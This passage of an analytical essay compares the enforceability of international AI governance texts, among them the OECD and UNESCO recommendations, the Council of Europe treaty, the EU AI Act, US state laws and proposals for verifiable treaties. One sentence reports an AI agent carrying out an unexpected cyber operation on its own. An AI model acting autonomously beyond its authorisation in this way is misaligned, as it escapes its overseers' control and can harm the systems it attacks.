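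Schools are one example of overlap. UNESCO published its framework of what students should learn about AI in 2024. The OECD and the European Commission have since developed an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, according to Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. A curriculum official in France could use either. It is hard to see what a teacher gains from having both, though the two may be compatible and competition may even improve them.

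The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that global AI governance is showing signs of fragmentation and proposes a system centred on the UN. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge University led the work. They argue that no country can deal with AI risks alone because the risks cross borders. They also report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from media reports, and journalists now write far more about AI, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. The source is the OECD's incident monitor, so the case against fragmentation relies partly on the work of a body outside the UN.

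Each side prefers a solution that suits its own members. A UN-centred system would favour China, which belongs to the UN but not to the OECD. The same document lists a proposal for a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization among China's contributions. That organization would add another forum to a system that its contributors already consider fragmented.

The burden on small governments is a stronger objection to the present arrangement. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. A ministry with three people who understand the subject can't follow the OECD, UNESCO, the WHO, the UN Dialogue and a yearly summit. The OECD accepts that meaningful participation requires capacity and knowledge. It also says that differing definitions, risk categories and reporting requirements raise companies' costs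 and make risk reduction less effective. That complaint is mainly about national and regional rules, though, and common international definitions are part of the remedy.

There is less evidence that governments deliberately choose the weakest forum. The clearest case is probably Britain's decision to leave bias and job losses to other bodies when it set the agenda for Bletchley. Britain may have sincerely wanted to avoid duplication, but it left difficult subjects to forums that could not compel anyone to act on them.

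Other cases fit the theory badly. China stayed out of the Seoul ministerial statement, which had sharper wording on severe risks, but it accepted UNESCO's sentence against mass surveillance, which the OECD's adherents never had to consider. UNESCO's Recommendation was a strange one to accept if China was looking for the least demanding text. The 140 or so countries that have accepted only UNESCO's Recommendation had no choice among the three texts to exploit.

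Accepting one text doesn't release a government from another. France has accepted all three, so it can't answer a question about social scoring by pointing out that the OECD's principles don't mention it. Karamanli's report also treats the texts as cumulative. Its draft resolution, which a committee of the assembly adopted in September 2026, invites governments to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty and to make their national strategies consistent with both the treaty and the OECD's principles. It also calls for a right to an explanation, qualified human intervention and a legal remedy when an automated system contributes to a dismissal or a refusal to hire. The proposal is a good model for turning a general principle into a precise rule, but it comes from parliamentarians and does not bind governments.

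On balance, the division of labour works fairly well for evidence, definitions and specialist advice, and poorly for deciding who must act. While all the texts are voluntary, a government gains little by choosing a weak forum, because it can already ignore the demanding texts. The incentive to choose one will grow if the Council of Europe's treaty takes effect, because a government that does not want binding duties could then decline them and say that it already follows the OECD's principles. The draft resolution still called for ratifications to bring the treaty into force in September 2026.

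## How the texts differ in enforceability

No government is legally required to do what the Bletchley Declaration, the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations, or the UNESCO and WHO guidance recommend. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention do create legal duties about AI, though the Convention, a treaty, has not yet taken effect. The table below applies the five questions to all seven texts.

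| Text | Legal duty? | Precise enough to break? | Who checks? | Who can complain, and where? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | No | Hardly anywhere | Nobody | Nobody | Political criticism |
| OECD Recommendation | No | In a few places, such as telling people they are dealing with AI | An OECD committee, which must report by 2029 and then at least every ten years | Nobody under the Recommendation; a separate set of Guidelines allows complaints about multinationals to National Contact Points | Political criticism; for a multinational, a public statement |
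| UNESCO Recommendation | Not for its content; yes for submitting it to national authorities and reporting | Yes for the duties of procedure; in places for the content | The General Conference, using governments' own reports | Nobody under the Recommendation | No penalty, even for failing to report |
| UNESCO guidance on generative AI | No | Yes on the minimum age of 13 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
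| WHO guidance on AI in health | No | In places, such as outside audits | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Framework Convention on AI | Yes, once in force | In places | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties | Affected people, to a national authority | No penalty in the treaty; governments negotiate |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mostly | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Anyone, to a national authority | Fines, orders to fix a product, withdrawal from the market |

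### Who has to report, and to whom

The Declaration created no secretariat, and the governments that agreed to it did not ask anyone to track what they did afterwards. The later summits could have taken on that tracking, but each host has chosen its own theme and drafted a new text. A government that did nothing about frontier AI after November 2023 has had to explain itself only if its own parliament or press asked.

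The OECD seems to know more than UNESCO about what governments are doing, even though UNESCO's members have a treaty duty to report and the OECD's adherents do not. The OECD runs a regular survey, and a voluntary survey run by a competent office can evidently produce more information than a legal duty that nobody follows up on.

UNESCO's guidance on generative AI and the WHO's documents were not adopted by a vote and have no reporting process, so they have the least formal standing. But they contain some of the most precise advice, and it is possible to check whether it is followed. For example, a school's rules can show whether it lets children under 13 use a chatbot alone, and a regulator can find out whether an independent auditor has examined a medical chatbot. The Declaration contains hardly any statements that can be checked this way. Governments accept general wording more readily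 than wording they could be held to, although UNESCO's Recommendation is a partial exception because of its sentences on medical decisions and legal personality.

### A model, a hospital and a school

Suppose in January 2027 an American company releases a frontier model in France without letting any outsider test it. A public hospital in Lyon starts using the model to rank emergency patients without first evaluating it for that purpose, and the model ranks a man with a stroke too low. A primary school nearby gives its ten-year-olds accounts to use the model by themselves. France has accepted the Declaration and both Recommendations and belongs to the WHO, so all the non-binding texts are relevant.

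| Text | Whom it addresses here | Who could complain, and where | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | The company, on safety testing; the French government, on policy | Nobody has a formal right; campaigners could write to ministers | Embarrassment at most |
| OECD Recommendation | All three organisations, as "AI actors", and the government | A patients' group could take the company, but not the hospital or school, to the French National Contact Point | Mediation and a public statement, without compensation |
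| UNESCO Recommendation | Mainly the French government, as regulator and as owner of the hospital | Nobody under the text; a journalist could ask what France has reported | An awkward question for a minister |
| UNESCO guidance | The education ministry, the school and the company | Parents could quote it to the ministry | The ministry acts if it agrees |
| WHO guidance | The company, the government and the hospital | The patient's lawyer could quote it in a French court | The court may treat it as evidence of good practice, or ignore it |

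The release does not breach any of these texts. Under the Declaration, the company has a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it can try to meet that through its own tests. If it had also signed the Seoul commitments, it would have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its models, but it could comply by stating that none had taken part.

The hospital departs from more of the advice. The WHO wants evidence that a tool is safe for a defined use before patients depend on it, and UNESCO's members agreed that humans should take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. The hospital could meet UNESCO's requirement by having a nurse confirm each ranking, even if she had only ten seconds to do it. None of these texts gives the patient a claim to compensation. He would have to sue under ordinary French medical negligence law, and the guidance on AI would not strengthen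 his case.

The parents probably have the quickest remedy, even though UNESCO's guidance has little formal authority. The French education ministry's framework bars pupils this young from using generative AI, and the ministry can tell the head teacher to close the accounts. Parents could also complain to France's data protection authority if the company or the school had used their children's data unlawfully. Since 1978, UNESCO has had a confidential procedure that lets individuals accuse a government of violating human rights in fields such as education. But the procedure isn't specific to AI, and a complaint about a few chatbot accounts would be unlikely to qualify.

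In each part of the case, the consequences of ignoring the international text depend less on the text's status than on whether someone in France already has authority over the organisation. A ministry has a great deal of authority over a school, somewhat less over a hospital's clinical decisions, and very little over a foreign developer unless a law provides it.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

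The Framework Convention on AI is meant to provide law of this kind. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The ratification was by the EU, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from member states. No EU country has signed separately, which for now leaves 15 candidates, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. A fifth ratification in December 2026, for example, would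 bring it into effect on 1 April 2027.

The Council of Europe treaty (2024) would give the patient in Lyon more than any of the non-binding texts does. France would be bound through the EU and would have to apply the treaty to public authorities, including a public hospital. People affected by a system with a significant impact on human rights must have enough information to contest its decisions and an effective way to complain to a national authority. Each party must also have an independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and money it needs.

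The treaty is weaker on private companies. A party must "address" the risks they create, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to the companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its choice at any time. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them in its declaration.

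Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the convention's published drafts and found that negotiators had weakened protections, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The drafting group met in confidence, and the official records of the plenary sessions do not show what each government wanted.

The exemptions matter even more for frontier AI. The treaty excludes national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty therefore would not normally cover a company training a dangerous model until the company made the model available. Even then, the duty to require testing before first use applies only "where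 appropriate".

Nobody outside a country could compel it to comply with the treaty. The parties must consult one another periodically and may make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. If two of them disagree, they must seek a peaceful settlement, but the treaty does not allow either to take the other to court. Each party has two years to send its first report, so the EU's might not arrive until the spring of 2029, about when the OECD's next report is due. A government could leave the treaty on little more than three months' notice.

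Stoyanova is more hopeful, arguing that general wording does not necessarily mean weak obligations and that the treaty's principles could guide the development of human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments are binding. That could give the AI treaty real force in Britain or Norway, but not in signatories outside the court's jurisdiction, such as the United States, Canada and Japan.

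The Council of Europe chose a framework convention, which sets broad principles, over a more detailed treaty. The 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons: detailed duties might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to be bound by general ones. So far, the evidence for the last reason is weak. Many states signed the convention, but more than two years later none has ratified it.

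### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act is much stronger because it applies directly to companies and officials can punish those that break it. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay important parts of it. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on many high-risk systems were due to start.

| Rules | Date of application |
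|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| New bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
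| High-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027, delayed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, delayed from 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before the rules applied | 2 August 2030 |

The EU explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up their national authorities in time. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what inspectors would accept. This is a reasonable excuse for companies, but patients and job applicants must wait another 16 months for protection because of delays they did not cause.

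The rules for general-purpose models still apply from their original dates. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are building one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

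The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

The Commission gained its new AI Act enforcement powers days after the first report of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation by itself (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its stronger powers when dialogue is not enough. That may work well with cooperative companies, although outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether the Commission is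 making progress through dialogue or being lenient.

Applied to the case in Lyon, the Act gives three very different results.

The company is in the weakest position. It must have evaluated the model itself, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act does not flatly require outside testing, but the EU's voluntary code of practice normally requires it for the most advanced models. A company that has not signed the code must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Businesses that build products on the model can complain to the AI Office, which can arrange the outside evaluation that the company skipped.

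The Act poses little legal risk to the hospital for several years. It lists ranking emergency patients as a high-risk use, and a hospital that uses a general model for such a purpose may take on a manufacturer's duties. But these rules start in December 2027, and systems already in use get extra time. The hospital could probably wait until August 2030 if it did not change the system significantly. The patient would still have to rely on negligence law, and possibly on the existing rules for medical devices.

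The high-risk rules may not apply to the school. The National Law Review (2026) includes education among the fields whose rules now start in December 2027, but the Act lists only particular uses within education, such as deciding admissions, marking work and watching for cheating. A chatbot that helps with homework does none of these. The Act also sets no minimum age, so UNESCO's guidance is stricter on this point than the EU's binding law.

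### How soft law becomes binding

Of the ways these texts can gain legal force, copying their wording into statute is the easiest to document. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD Recommendation. The main difference is that the Act makes autonomy and adaptiveness part of the definition itself, while the Recommendation mentions them in a closing sentence. The Framework Convention follows the OECD wording even more closely.

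Once a definition is in a statute, its borderline cases have financial consequences. Under the OECD's wording, it was unclear whether an expert system that applies rules written by doctors counted as AI. The regulation of July 2026 includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI types for the bodies that assess high-risk products, so EU legislators evidently regard at least some of them as AI. But the EU took only vocabulary from the OECD and set the duties and fines itself.

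Laws now require some AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which used to be voluntary. A few developers began publishing them in 2023, and many more promised to at the Seoul summit. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

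These large developers must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators helped assess it. They must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the law also defines catastrophe, broadly as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

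The company in the Lyon example could still release its model in California without outside testing, as long as it disclosed this and had not committed to such testing in its framework. If it broke the law, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act. Publicity and the risk of further lawsuits may worry the company more than the penalty.

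New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The two states' laws are similar enough that a developer can write one framework for both.

The EU has gone further for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, which include many chatbots built by the developers of their underlying models. If a company under investigation offers to change its conduct, the office can now make that offer binding and fine the company for breaking it. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. The Seoul commitments had no similar enforcement, and companies could reinterpret or abandon them with few consequences.

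Public buyers can turn principles into contract terms through procurement. In 2018, Amsterdam wrote standard clauses that require suppliers of algorithmic systems to explain how their products work and to allow audits. Experts supported by the European Commission later based model clauses on them, which any public buyer in the EU can adopt.

Procurement contracts can enforce whatever principles the buyer prefers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts must require a supplier that violates these principles to pay for removing its model. Many supporters of the OECD's or UNESCO's principles would dislike Trump's, but the legal method is the same.

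Courts and regulators can also give effect to soft law. In August 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a case in which a judge had consulted ChatGPT while deciding on an autistic child's health care. The court drew on UNESCO's work on AI, including the Recommendation, to set out principles for judges, and ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines. Colombian judges now have instructions that reflect the Recommendation, although it does not bind Colombia. One example does not show how often this happens, and a court in a different legal tradition might have given UNESCO's views no weight.

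Legislators can invite courts to consider such texts. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company accused of misusing AI may have a defence if it found the problem through its own review and substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The law names a framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but also accepts other national or international ones. A company that carefully followed the OECD's guidance on due diligence could at least argue that it qualifies.

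### Does soft law delay binding rules or prepare them?

Critics argue that soft law lets governments put off binding rules. A minister who has agreed to principles can tell voters that the government is acting, and companies can cite their voluntary promises as a reason to delay legislation. Officials who understand AI are also scarce, and negotiating a declaration takes weeks they could use to draft a bill. Golpayegani and colleagues think the early texts' lack of legal force limited their practical effect, and they present the AI Act as the EU's response.

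Defenders of soft law answer that it prepares for binding law. Governments can agree on it quickly, test definitions before anyone faces a fine, and learn which demands companies can meet. When a legislature is ready to act, it has wording that people in other countries already understand.

The EU, Britain and the United States all accepted both the OECD Recommendation and the Bletchley Declaration, but their records on legislation differ. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, only two years after the Recommendation. In 2024 British ministers promised a law on the most powerful models, but none has passed. Some US states have legislated, but Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The EU's early start counts against the theory that soft law by itself delays legislation, and Britain's lack of a law counts against the theory that soft law reliably leads to it. Domestic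 politics seems to explain much more than either theory.

Each argument is partly right. Soft law has clearly supplied the content of some binding rules, as the OECD's definition and the safety frameworks show. This is much less evident in health and education, where it is hard to find a binding rule based on WHO or UNESCO guidance. Turning soft law into binding rules seems to have worked best where many countries needed the same definition or where leading companies already had a practice that a law could require.

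The argument that voluntary commitments delay legislation is strongest for Britain, which hoped at Bletchley to make such commitments binding "in due course" and still has not done so. Nobody can know whether Parliament would have acted sooner without them, but a promise with no date was easy to postpone. Future texts could reduce this problem by setting a date on which governments must decide whether to legislate and publish their reasons.

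Binding rules can also take years to apply. The AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The Council of Europe began considering a legal framework in May 2019, the month the OECD adopted its Recommendation, and its treaty is still not in force. The AI Act was delayed partly by a shortage of good technical standards, which it depends on even though they are voluntary.

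### Proposals for a treaty that someone could verify

Some campaigners and researchers think the most dangerous AI needs an international treaty with inspections. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to enforce those limits robustly. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline.

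Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, went further two months later and drafted an agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the outside estimates for training GPT-4, and would move large collections of AI chips into monitored data centres. This limit would stop companies from training models like today's leading ones from scratch. Governments that doubt the danger will see the limit as an enormous sacrifice, but the researchers think a higher one would leave too little margin for error.

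Most proposals for verification rely on chips, because advanced AI needs many of them and only a few companies can make them. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, described how inspectors might check compliance with a limit on training.

1. Governments track where the most advanced chips go after they leave the factory.
2. Each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
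3. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors take a sample of chips, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the developer's record could have produced them.
5. If it could not, or if chips are missing, the inspectors suspect an undeclared run.

An inspector would not have to trust the developer's account, which is a great advantage over all reporting under the existing texts. But today's chips would need changes before they could do all of this securely, and companies would worry about spies among the inspectors. Better methods also let developers get the same results with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation would gradually allow more dangerous models. A country with a hidden stock of chips could evade the system for a time.

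A new treaty on dangerous training runs, negotiated mainly between the United States and China and then opened to others, seems more promising than building on the Framework Convention. The convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the ozone agreements developed in a similar way. But the convention excludes defence and most research, which a treaty on dangerous training runs would have to cover. China has not signed it and, because it took no part in the negotiations, could join only after the convention is in force and with the consent of every party.

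Neither government has seemed very willing to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, and the White House's science adviser rejected centralised oversight of AI in February 2026. A more modest agreement could start with governments declaring to one another any training runs above a certain size and letting inspectors test the verification methods at a few sites, without yet having to stop anything. Companies would lose little, and the inspectors would find out whether their methods work before anyone's security depended on them.
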